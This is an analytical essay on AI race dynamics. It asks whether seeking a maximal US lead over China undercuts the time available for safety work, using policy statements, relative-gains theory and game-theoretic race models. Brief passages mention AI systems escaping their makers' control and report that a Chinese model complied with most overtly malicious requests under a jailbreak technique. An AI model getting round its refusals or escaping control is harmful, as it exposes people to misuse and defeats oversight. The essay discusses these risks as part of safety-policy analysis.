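# Does seeking the largest possible AI lead undermine the safety margin it is meant to provide?

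## What are the lead and the safety margin that leaders say they want?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. They compete for customers and staff, and their governments see the competition as a contest for military and economic power. Many of the companies' leaders also believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example if a system escaped its makers' control. Preventing that takes careful work, and a developer that stops to do this work may be overtaken by one that doesn't.

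A common argument for getting further ahead in AI is that a developer or country with a big enough lead can slow down and make its systems safe before anyone catches up. On this view, a bigger lead gives more time for care. But building and holding a lead also require speed, and a rival that sees the gap widening may hurry too, so pursuing the lead could use up the time it was meant to provide.

The *leader* is the competitor in front, and the *follower* is the one behind. The *lead* is the distance between the leader and its nearest rival. The *frontier* is the capability of the most advanced existing AI system.

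Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest version of the claim that a lead provides a safety margin in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the attempt to work out what an AI model is doing by looking at its internal workings. He wanted the US to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, partly because democracies with a lead of one or two years could "spend" some of it getting interpretability to work before they built the most powerful systems. He thought that if the US and China reached those systems at the same time, any slowdown would be essentially impossible.

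A footnote to that passage weakens it considerably. Amodei was "quite skeptical" that even companies inside democratic countries could slow down to address risk, given how much money AI is worth, and thought it only just possible with compelling evidence of danger. So a lead over China would remove one reason to hurry, but competition at home would remain.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

The best-known phrase for the goal comes from an argument about technology exports, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made at a summit on emerging technologies on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the older American policy was out of date. He described it as a "sliding scale", under which the US needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said certain technologies were so foundational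 that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible", and gave as examples advanced logic and memory chips, which do a computer's calculating and hold its data. He mentioned AI elsewhere in the speech as one of a family of computing technologies, but did not include AI safety among his reasons for seeking the lead.

Sullivan has since given much the same explanation. In a March 2026 interview with The Wire China, he said that officials in 2022 already expected AI to transform nearly everything and thought that *compute*, the processing power that AI systems need, was central to it. A big lead in compute would help the US sustain a lead in AI, particularly for national security. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, he defended the chip controls more bluntly, saying that a country shouldn't give a serious competitor something it can use against that country. He has also insisted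 that the policy was narrow, seeking the largest possible lead only in a "small yard" of sensitive technologies behind a "high fence".

By October 2024 he was applying the goal to AI itself. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, said that American companies had given the country "a lead that we want to extend", and warned that slow deployment could squander it, because a country with the best models could still lose to a rival that put its own to use faster. He also discussed safety at some length, but his argument ran in the opposite direction from Amodei's. He said testing and oversight would help the US move faster, because officials hesitate to use systems they don't trust. He compared this to early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster.

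Sullivan saw safety as a way to gain a lead, while Amodei sees a lead as a way to make room for safety. Both can be true, but Sullivan's argument that safety makes you faster gives no reason to take precautions that slow you down.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, used Sullivan's phrase a year later in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) recommended policies to give the US and its allies "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and in the range of scientific, technological and manufacturing fields that AI could transform within years, a much wider scope than Sullivan's. His reasons were military strength, economic growth and the spread of democratic values. He separately recommended common standards under which developers would test models before release and publish what they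 found, but he didn't present the lead as a way to give developers time for that testing.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) combines the security case and the safety case, and is built around two scenarios. In the one Anthropic hopes for, the US has tightened its controls on chips, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind because they have smuggled chips, rented computers abroad and used *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

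The paper's safety argument concerns the second, neck-and-neck world. With Chinese developers close behind or level, private firms in both countries would feel more pressure to release new models quickly and skip safety measures. Governments might hold off from regulating for fear of falling behind. The mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic presumably has some knowledge of it as one of the firms that would feel the pressure. But the proposed controls would hold back Anthropic's competitors, so it also has an interest in the conclusion.

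Alongside this argument, Anthropic offers evidence about the safety of Chinese AI. It reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. This is a good reason to think that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but it doesn't tell us much about close races. Better evidence would show the same developer behaving more carefully when its lead was long than when it was short, and Anthropic doesn't make that comparison.

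In the hopeful scenario, China can't match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms. Anthropic also expects a large lead to help in talks with China about safety. But in this scenario the American lead is still growing, and a country that stops for six months of safety work shortens its lead, at least for a while. If the lead keeps growing, either nobody is using it for safety work or the leader is fast enough to do so and still pull away. The paper doesn't say which, and it sets aside no part of the 12 to 24 months for safety work.

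### How much of a lead, and a lead in what?

People who say they want to lead in AI may have any of several aims, and they often shift between them. The most modest is not to fall behind, which is compatible with parity. A *sufficient lead* is one just large enough for a stated purpose, such as Amodei's one or two years for interpretability or the old export policy's couple of generations. A *maximal lead* is the largest one attainable, which Sullivan asked for in 2022 and Chhabra in 2025. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months looks like a sufficient lead because it is a specific length of time, but the company doesn't tie it to any task that would take that long.

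A leader that wants a sufficient lead can stop extending it at some point and turn to the safety work the lead was meant to allow. A leader that wants the largest possible lead never has enough, so every month of safety work counts as a loss. The argument that a lead gives time for care supports only a sufficient lead, or a somewhat larger one as insurance, since nobody knows exactly how much safety work advanced AI will need. Wanting more than that requires other reasons. Amodei gave one in June 2026, when he compared a nation facing a rival three years behind it in AI to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. That is a military argument for having a very long lead, but not for using any of it on safety work.

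A lead can be measured in time or in capability, and the choice matters. A lead in time is how many months the follower needs to get to where the leader is now. A lead in capability is what the leader's systems can do that the follower's can't. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that, with access to it, Firefox's developers could fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A three-month lead is a small gap in capability when models improve slowly, but a large one if AI has begun to speed up AI research.

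The US has a much larger lead over China in compute than in model capability. Anthropic puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. In the same paper, it cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US lead at a few months in research and development and about nine to one in compute.

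It is uncertain how far a lead in chips turns into a lead in AI. Sullivan told The Wire China that this part of the story "is yet to be fully written". A lead is also worth less, however it is measured, if the follower can steal or copy what produced it. As Parrack points out, a rival that steals the leader's models or copies its methods might close much or all of the gap overnight, and the leading labs are not on course to be secure against a determined state.

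### The safety margin

The *safety margin* is the time or effort that a leader can spend on safety and still be ahead afterwards. In the simplest case, a leader that is nine months ahead and needs six months of safety work can stop improving its system's capabilities, do the work, and start again with a three-month lead. If the work took twelve months, the follower would pass it after nine months.

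Nothing here requires the leader to use its nine-month lead for safety work. It could instead use the time to develop its next product or to extend the lead to twelve months.

The sum also assumes that the follower keeps to its old pace and that the safety work will take six months, but nobody knows how long it will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that developers hold back the growth of capabilities, and estimated that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of several months is shorter than that, while the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be roughly enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He says the American lead over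 China is "nowhere near that long" and concludes that the US probably needs an international agreement. If he's right about the years, even the lead in Anthropic's hopeful scenario is too short for the work.

A leader with more compute than its rival can spend some of it on safety without stopping its research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has around 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If the two labs' systems are equally capable, this might make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast, rather than 3.5 times, because research doesn't divide neatly into parallel jobs. The lab could match its rival's pace with about 29% of its compute (1 divided by 3.5) and put the other 71% into safety, security or serving customers. That is a surprisingly large safety margin for a lab that is only months ahead. But it lasts only as long as the compute advantage does,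 and some safety work may take time that more chips can't shorten.

### What the rival does

Whether a leader will use its margin depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory studies such situations, in which each player's best choice depends on the choices of others. Its central idea is the *equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes an equilibrium stable, even if the outcome is not good for any of the players.

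Suppose two developers can each hold back for safety or rush. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two well-known games, and the rival's payoffs mirror them. The numbers are invented and only their order matters; higher is better.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It rushes, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both rush | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival rushes | 0 | 0 |

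In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to rush, and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The *stag hunt* differs only in that the top two payoffs are swapped, so a developer whose rival holds back prefers to hold back too. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both rush, and the players can get stuck in the worse one just because neither trusts the other. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare instead.

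*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the US and China is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could set off a war, escape control or upset a country's own political system, and if those dangers are serious, both countries would prefer that neither build it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Which game the states are in, and so what they do, depends on the size of the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm a catastrophe would do and how uncertain the technology is. Both race when they are nearly level and fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe. Under other conditions, both pause, or the leader pauses while the follower races on.

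So the value of a larger lead depends partly on the *payoffs*, meaning what each competitor stands to gain by winning and to lose by coming second or causing a disaster. It matters a great deal whether the competitors see the disaster as a *shared hazard*, a risk that one of them creates and all of them bear.

Another is the *number of competitors*. The table has two players, as does most discussion of the US and China, but Amodei's footnote was about companies on the same side. An American developer may be a year ahead of every Chinese developer but only a few weeks ahead of its closest American rival, in which case the lead that matters for its own decisions is a few weeks.

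The remaining condition is *observability*, or how quickly and accurately a competitor can see what its rivals have built and whether they have slowed. Sullivan said in 2025 that America was ahead at the frontier, but added, "We could debate by how much." Anthropic calls estimates of the gap "necessarily uncertain". A developer that can't tell whether it is nine months ahead or three doesn't know whether it can do six months of safety work without losing its lead. In a stag hunt, it also can't tell whether the other side is holding back.

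## Does wanting to stay ahead of a rival rule out cooperating with it?

The two developers in the stag hunt care only about what they themselves get, which political scientists call *absolute gains*. A leader that wants to stay ahead also cares about *relative gains*, or how much more or less it gets than its rival. It might turn down a deal that is good for both of them because the rival would gain more. Political scientists argued for years about how far this limits cooperation between countries.

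Both sides of the argument started from *anarchy*, which here means only that no authority above states can make them keep their promises. Neoliberal institutionalists, among them Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, thought the main obstacle to cooperation was cheating. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma that expect to meet repeatedly can each threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats, and international institutions can help by making cheating easier to spot. Realists, who think insecurity drives most of what states do, replied that an agreement could fail even if every state was going to keep it.

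Kenneth Waltz explained in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) why insecure states may not cooperate even when both could gain. They have to ask "Who will gain more?", because if the gains split two to one, the state with the bigger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Uncertainty about what the other state will want later is enough to cause this worry, even if neither is hostile now.

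### How much does a gap matter?

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, turned Waltz's point into a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about absolute gains. The higher k is, the more the state minds each unit by which its partner comes out ahead.

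Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to a deal in which a state expects to get 25 and expects its partner to get 60. The gap is 35, so with a k of 0.7 the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, which is just enough to accept. With a k of 1 it is worth −10, and the state refuses. Lieshout meant this as a criticism, because Grieco had also written that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if its partners gain more from it, even when its own gain is large. By that rule the state should turn the deal down, but under the formula it accepts at any k below about 0.71.

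The formula seems to describe a matter of degree, and Grieco's own historical examples fit it better than they fit the flat rule. Europe's attempt at an economic and monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976, apparently because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was getting too much out of it. The same concern shaped its successor, the European Monetary System, which spread the gains more evenly, and special subsidies helped to attract Italy and Ireland. These countries were friendly, though, and such a compromise should be harder to reach between enemies.

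Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies, and to vary widely. It is low between countries that are confident they will never fight each other, such as the US and Canada. It is higher if the partner is a long-standing adversary, if the issue is security rather than prosperity, if the state's relative power is already declining, and if the partner can easily convert its gains into other kinds of power. Grieco likened k to the number in Lewis Richardson's arms race model that measures how strongly a state feels it must match its rival's new weapons.

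Most of this list applies to the US and China in AI. They are rivals, both governments treat AI as a security matter, and a model that writes good commercial software can also help attack an enemy's software. Institutionalists would probably also expect some difficulty cooperating here. Keohane allowed that relative gains could hinder cooperation when states compete for something like status, which only one of them can have more of, and Charles Lipson expected relative gains to matter in security relationships.

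A state that wants to stay ahead need not want the largest lead it can get. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they compare themselves with others because they fear falling behind. Some states may also want the widest possible gap in their favour, but Grieco denied that this was the core of realism. Realists still disagree about it. *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* contrasts offensive realists, who think states should constantly seek more power, with defensive realists, who think too much power can be self-defeating. Waltz warned, in a passage the article quotes, that "excessive strength may prompt other states to increase their arms" and combine against the strongest.

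### From a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, worked out what happens to a game when its players start to care about relative gains. Call the weight on relative gains r, which runs from 0 to 1, and give absolute gains the remaining weight, 1 − r. An outcome that pays you A and your rival B is then worth

(1 − r)A + r(A − B) = A − rB

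This is Grieco's formula on a different scale. His formula rearranges to (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing by 1 + k, which changes nobody's choices, gives V − rW with r = k/(1 + k), so a k of one third is the same as an r of 0.25.

In a stag hunt between two AI developers, each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back for safety. If one rushes while the other holds back, the one that rushes gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both rush, each gets 2. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and mutual rushing is a little less bad than before.

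For a developer that puts weight r on relative gains, mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4r, because its rival also gets 4. Rushing while the rival holds back is worth 3 whatever r is, because the rival gets nothing. Mutual rushing is worth 2 − 2r, and holding back while the rival rushes is worth −3r.

| What happens | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
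| It rushes, the rival holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both rush | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| It holds back, the rival rushes | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −3 |

When r is 0, a developer that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, because it values that outcome at 4 and rushing at 3. At r = 0.25, the two choices are worth the same. Above 0.25, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 0.5, for example, both developers rush and each values the outcome at 1, although each would have valued mutual restraint at 2. The game changes only because the developers mind more about each other's success, since the technology and the danger stay the same.

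At r = 1 the game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are both worth 0, because neither changes the gap, so the developers have nothing left to gain by cooperating.

Concern with relative gains makes restraint harder well before r reaches 0.25, because a developer needs to be more confident that its rival will also hold back. A developer should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least (2 + r)/(3 − 3r). This threshold is 67% when r is 0, 78% when r is 0.1, and 92% when r is 0.2. Few governments could be that confident about a secret project in another country.

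One such competitor is also enough to prevent cooperation. If the leader has an r of 0.5 and the follower an r of 0, the leader rushes whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and rushes too, since rushing then gets it 2 rather than 0. Each ends up with 2 in absolute terms, when it could have had 4.

Grieco's distinction between fearing to fall behind and wanting to be ahead matters a lot here. His formula counts a gap in the state's favour as a benefit, though he thought gaps in the partner's favour mattered more. Suppose a developer cared only about gaps in its rival's favour. However large k was, rushing against a restrained rival would then be worth 3 and mutual restraint would still be worth 4, so mutual restraint would remain an equilibrium. The developer would need more trust to take part, because being left behind would hurt more. With a k of 1, it would have to be 83%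 sure of its rival's restraint, instead of 67%. Reassurance could still work on this developer, but not on one that wants the gap for its own sake, because the rival's restraint gives that developer the chance to get ahead.

Snidal concluded that relative gains do impede cooperation between two actors, and that they are a good reason for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. He also found that they matter much less if the situation wasn't already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still if there are more than two competitors. In the example, the game remains a stag hunt as long as r is no higher than 0.25. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation gets harder as soon as r rises above 0. If two developers play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table repeatedly, with no fixed end, and any cheating ends cooperation for good, then cooperation can last at an r of 0 as long as each round matters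 to the players at least a third as much as the one before. At an r of 0.5, each round has to matter at least 71% as much.

A leader that seeks the largest possible lead in a technology is in effect choosing a high r, at least for that technology. If it cares only about the size of the lead, its r is 1. Sullivan's 2022 policy change raised r for advanced chips, and his "small yard" was a promise to keep r low for everything else. A leader that wants only a sufficient lead can lower its r once it has one, and then judge a proposal mostly by what it would gain itself.

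### Why would anyone have a high r?

So far, r has described what a competitor wants. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states' concern with relative gains comes from the constraints they face rather than from their preferences.

As Miller (2024) explains in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a competitive market both want to maximise profit, and they explain the difference in behaviour by the difference in the market. If realists and institutionalists assume different preferences, they are arguing about assumptions, and observing what states do will not settle their disagreement.

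The states in Powell's model want to do as well as they can for themselves and don't value being ahead for its own sake. If one of them can turn a relative gain into force against the other without too much harm to itself, a gap today threatens what the other will have later, so even these states have to worry about who gains more. If using force would do the attacker too much harm, the gap poses no such threat, and the same states can cooperate without any change in their preferences. Realism and institutionalism therefore describe the same kind of state in different circumstances.

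In AI, then, much depends on whether a lead can be used to coerce or disarm a rival. Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen assumes that a three-year lead could be. But China, unlike the swordsmen, has nuclear weapons, and as long as it can retaliate with them, an attacker would suffer enormous damage even if it had much better AI. A lead would be far easier to use this way if AI could find hidden missiles and submarines, disable launch systems, or shoot down nearly every missile fired. Nobody knows whether or when AI could do these things, and military planners who can't rule them out may act as if they were possible.

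A lead also has to last long enough to use. An army needs time to turn a better model into working weapons and learn to fight with them, so a lead of a few months may be gone before it has any military effect. That would change if AI greatly sped up AI research, because a small gap could then grow by itself until the follower could no longer catch up. This is the sort of convertible gain that Grieco thought would raise k, and it would give even a peaceful follower good reason to care about a short lead.

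Companies in the same country can't use force on each other, but they can take each other's customers and researchers, and a company that falls far enough behind may not survive. Unlike states, though, they have a government above them that could make them all slow down together. This makes a high r between companies easier to address.

If Powell is right, a leader has some control over how much its rival worries about the gap. For example, it could keep its AI away from the rival's nuclear forces, which would make a lead of the same size less threatening. A leader that seeks the largest possible lead because it would be militarily decisive makes its lead more threatening, and should expect the follower's r to rise along with its own.

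Military competition can also be self-reinforcing. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled states that arm because they aren't sure whether others want their territory. Arming to deter an attack is expensive, so a heavily armed state benefits less from the status quo. This makes fighting relatively more attractive to it and gives its neighbours more reason to arm. A country that spent enormous sums on an AI lead purely for deterrence could become more alarming to its rival in the same way, although an AI lead, unlike most weapons, can recover some of its cost commercially.

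On the other hand, Lieshout thinks that differences in capability make states less sensitive to uneven gains, and so more likely to cooperate. This is plausible for the leader, but only if it is content with a comfortable lead. A country that is two years ahead can agree to something that helps its rival catch up by two months and still be comfortably in front, whereas the same agreement would erase a two-month lead.

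### What the two sides conceded

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the question in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out important sources of sensitivity to relative gains besides the usefulness of force.

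Snidal answered with a new proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. The proof didn't rely on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell defended trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints to see what each could explain. Both said they were building on realism as well as institutionalism.

Both sides made modest concessions. Grieco granted that Powell's approach was useful, though incomplete. Snidal had already accepted in 1991 that relative gains are a real obstacle when there are only two competitors, which is how most people describe the US and China in AI. By the end, the three disagreed about how often relative gains matter and why, but none argued that states care only about absolute gains or that they always put relative gains first.

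Miller thinks the whole debate was badly framed. Following Powell's later work, he says that scholars had treated a state's concern about relative gains as a cause, when it is an effect of how insecure the state is. He also points out that the game changes completely if one player can destroy the other. This is a serious problem for the institutionalists' hope that repeated dealings will keep states honest. If a developer believes that the first to reach superintelligence can end the contest, it has no reason to fear later retaliation, because it expects no later rounds. Someone who expects AI to keep spreading among several strong competitors can still rely on repeated dealings.

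### A loss that both sides share

Waltz asked how to divide a gain, but much of the danger from advanced AI is that a catastrophe could leave both competitors with far less than they started with, or with nothing.

Grieco compared what each partner would gain from cooperating but, as Lieshout noticed, didn't consider what would happen to them if they didn't cooperate. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance against it, even if it hates that its ally will gain much more. Similarly, in *chicken*, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, a driver who expects the other to keep going will swerve and accept the humiliation to avoid a crash.

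Miller, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, distinguishes what two states divide from the benefits of settling the division. When China and India reaffirmed their existing border arrangements in 1993, the division itself was zero-sum, because any land one held was land the other didn't. Both could enjoy the goodwill that followed, which Miller calls a dividend. First place in AI is like the land, because only one competitor can have it, while avoiding a catastrophe is more like the dividend.

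The stag hunt shows how the two combine. Suppose that if either developer rushes, both can expect to lose a further amount H, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost. A 10% chance of losing 80, for instance, makes H equal to 8. A developer with weight r on relative gains counts its own loss of H in full but takes some comfort from its rival's equal loss, so to that developer the hazard is worth −(1 − r)H. Rushing against a restrained rival is now worth 3 − (1 − r)H, while mutual restraint is still worth 4 − 4r. Restraint is at least as good if

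r ≤ 1 − 3/(4 + H)

With no hazard, this gives the old limit of 0.25. The limit rises to 0.5 when H is 2 and to 0.75 when H is 8. So if the danger is large enough, two fierce rivals can have good reason to hold back together while remaining rivals. This is much more hopeful than what Grieco alone would suggest.

However, if a side cares only about its lead (r = 1), no shared hazard is large enough to justify cooperation, because a disaster that harms both sides equally leaves the lead unchanged. Probably no government or company has ever been that single-minded. But officials whose job is to protect a lead, and who are judged by its size, will tend to give too little weight to any danger that doesn't change it.

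The calculation also depends on the leader believing that its own rushing is dangerous. If the leader thinks a catastrophe would come only from a more careless rival, its own H is zero, and the limit for r returns to 0.25.

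## Would a self-interested leader spend its lead on safety?

A leader that believes its own rushing is dangerous still has to decide how much of its lead to give up for safety. Economists and AI researchers have modelled that decision by assuming each developer cares only about its own payoff. In the best-known model, a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, until it takes every available one. In a newer model, the leader with the longest lead can be the least willing to slow down.

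### How much safety can a leader afford?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team with an s of 0.8 therefore has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The losers never build theirs, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

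A team gets 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the expected payoffs as s for the winner and (1 − e)s for a loser, where s is the winner's safety.

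Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's lead in capability D. Suppose the leader chooses a safety of s. The follower starts D behind, so to get the higher score it must choose a safety below s − D. The most it can expect from winning is therefore just under s − D, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It will cut its precautions and win if

s − D > (1 − e)s

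which simplifies to s > D/e. If the leader's safety is above D/e, the follower can profitably undercut it. At D/e or below, the follower would rather lose than take the risk it would need to take to win. The leader wants its safety to be as high as possible without losing, because its payoff when it wins is simply s. So it chooses

s = min(1, D/e)

where the 1 is there because safety can't go above 100%.

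With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, D/e is 0.5. The table shows why the leader stops there.

| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win | Follower's best payoff from undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A fully safe leader would lose this race, because the follower could beat it while still having a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. The leader would then cut safety to get back in front, the follower would cut again, and so on down to a safety level of 0.5. (Lower levels are stable too, but only if the follower has cut its precautions so far that it would regret winning.) The result is a 50% chance of disaster, even though the leader has a real advantage and would much prefer to be careful.

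The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 here, although its lead is only 0.3, because the follower also fears a disaster and won't go below a safety level of 0.2 to win. At an enmity of 1, the follower would give up all safety to win, so the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead. Subtracting months of safety work from months of lead therefore describes the most hostile kind of race.

### A longer lead or a less hostile follower

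If the lead doubles to 0.6 and enmity stays at 0.6, the leader takes every precaution, so a larger lead adds no safety. In the model, the smallest lead needed for full safety is therefore equal to enmity.

But a lead can also alarm the follower. Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.15 and the follower's enmity is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.5. The leader then doubles its lead to 0.3, and the frightened follower doubles its enmity to 0.6. The leader's safety is still 0.5. If its lead then grows by a third, to 0.4, while enmity rises to 1, its safety falls to 0.4. A longer lead makes the leader safer only if getting it raises enmity by a smaller percentage than it raises the lead.

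Enmity in this model never exceeds 1, so a lead of 1 is always enough. With that lead, a leader taking every precaution could still match a follower taking none. This is a very long lead if precautions slow development a lot.

Armstrong and colleagues gave both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The leader expects to win, so how much it would hate losing doesn't affect its choice. Its choice depends on how bad the follower thinks the leader's victory would be, and the leader has some influence over that.

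Caring about relative gains raises enmity in this sense. Suppose the follower would get an absolute gain of 0.4 from the leader's safe victory and 1 from its own. If it cares only about absolute gains, its enmity is 0.6. If it puts a weight of 0.2 on relative gains, it values its own victory at 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92 and the leader's at 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The leader's victory is then worth only 22% as much to it as its own, so its enmity is 0.78. A leader with a lead of 0.3 could then have room for a safety of only 0.38, instead of 0.5.

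It works the other way too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. In their model this can achieve a lot. If chance sets two teams' capabilities, anywhere from 0 to 1, and both teams know the result, the average risk of disaster is 67% at an enmity of 1 and 42% at an enmity of 0.5. (They also found that extra teams usually make matters worse, and that better information often does.)

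Bova and colleagues studied one way to lower enmity, a *windfall clause*, under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose both teams in the first example promise half the prize to good causes, and each values money it donates at 60% of money it keeps. By their formula, effective enmity drops from 0.6 to 0.375. With the same lead of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64, even though it would give away half the prize, and the follower's doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

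So a selfish leader might do better by sharing its prize than by extending its lead. But the follower has to believe the leader's promise to share. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that had just won a race to transform the world might be powerful enough to ignore a contract.

### What if the top score doesn't always win?

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), the journal version of the model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman offer it as a guide only if its results hold up in more realistic models. One unrealistic assumption is that the team with the top score is certain to win.

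The blog post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes much of the pressure to cut corners to the rule that the team ahead always wins. If two teams are almost level, a tiny reduction in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. That gain outweighs any tiny increase in danger, so each team keeps reducing its safety below the other's. In a real race, nobody knows for certain who will win, so a tiny reduction in safety improves a team's chances only slightly.

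For two developers in that position, the post derives a rule. A developer should move resources from safety to speed only if

(percentage fall in its chance of being safe) ÷ (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < (share of value it expects to lose if the rival wins)

The right-hand side can't be more than 1 unless the developer thinks the rival's victory would be worse than a disaster. Without that belief, a step that makes a safe outcome 2% less likely and victory 1% more likely is never worth taking, however much the developer dislikes its rival. If the rival is so careful that the developer would prefer the rival's victory to its own risky one, the right-hand side is negative, and the developer should move resources towards safety.

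A lead still helps under this rule, because a developer that is already likely to win has less to gain. A developer with a 50% chance of winning could at most double that chance, while one with a 90% chance could raise it by at most a ninth. But the benefit comes gradually, and there is no point like D = e after which a longer lead adds nothing.

Roussel and colleagues use a smoother contest of this sort in their model of two states that each race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their most hostile case, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Two evenly matched states will then each pause alongside the other only if they think a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state with a lead of 0.1 on the model's scale of capability, which would win 73% of the time if both did the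 same thing, that threshold falls to about 0.4. A state with a lead of 0.2 would win 88% of the time, and it pauses alongside a paused follower even if a catastrophe does it no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

However, if the follower keeps racing, a leader with a lead of 0.2 pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.35 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The longer lead also gives the follower more reason to race. So the conclusion that a long lead makes a leader more careful still holds when the contest is uncertain, but the follower may keep racing while the leader is careful.

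### A race with no finish line

In all these models the race ends when somebody wins. Commercial AI development has no obvious end, and a company that gets ahead earns money from being ahead. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms in that situation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026).

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier, which is the leader's capability, is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows with the distance between the frontier and the threshold. The follower's capability doesn't affect this risk. Pausing doesn't remove the risk right away, because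 existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

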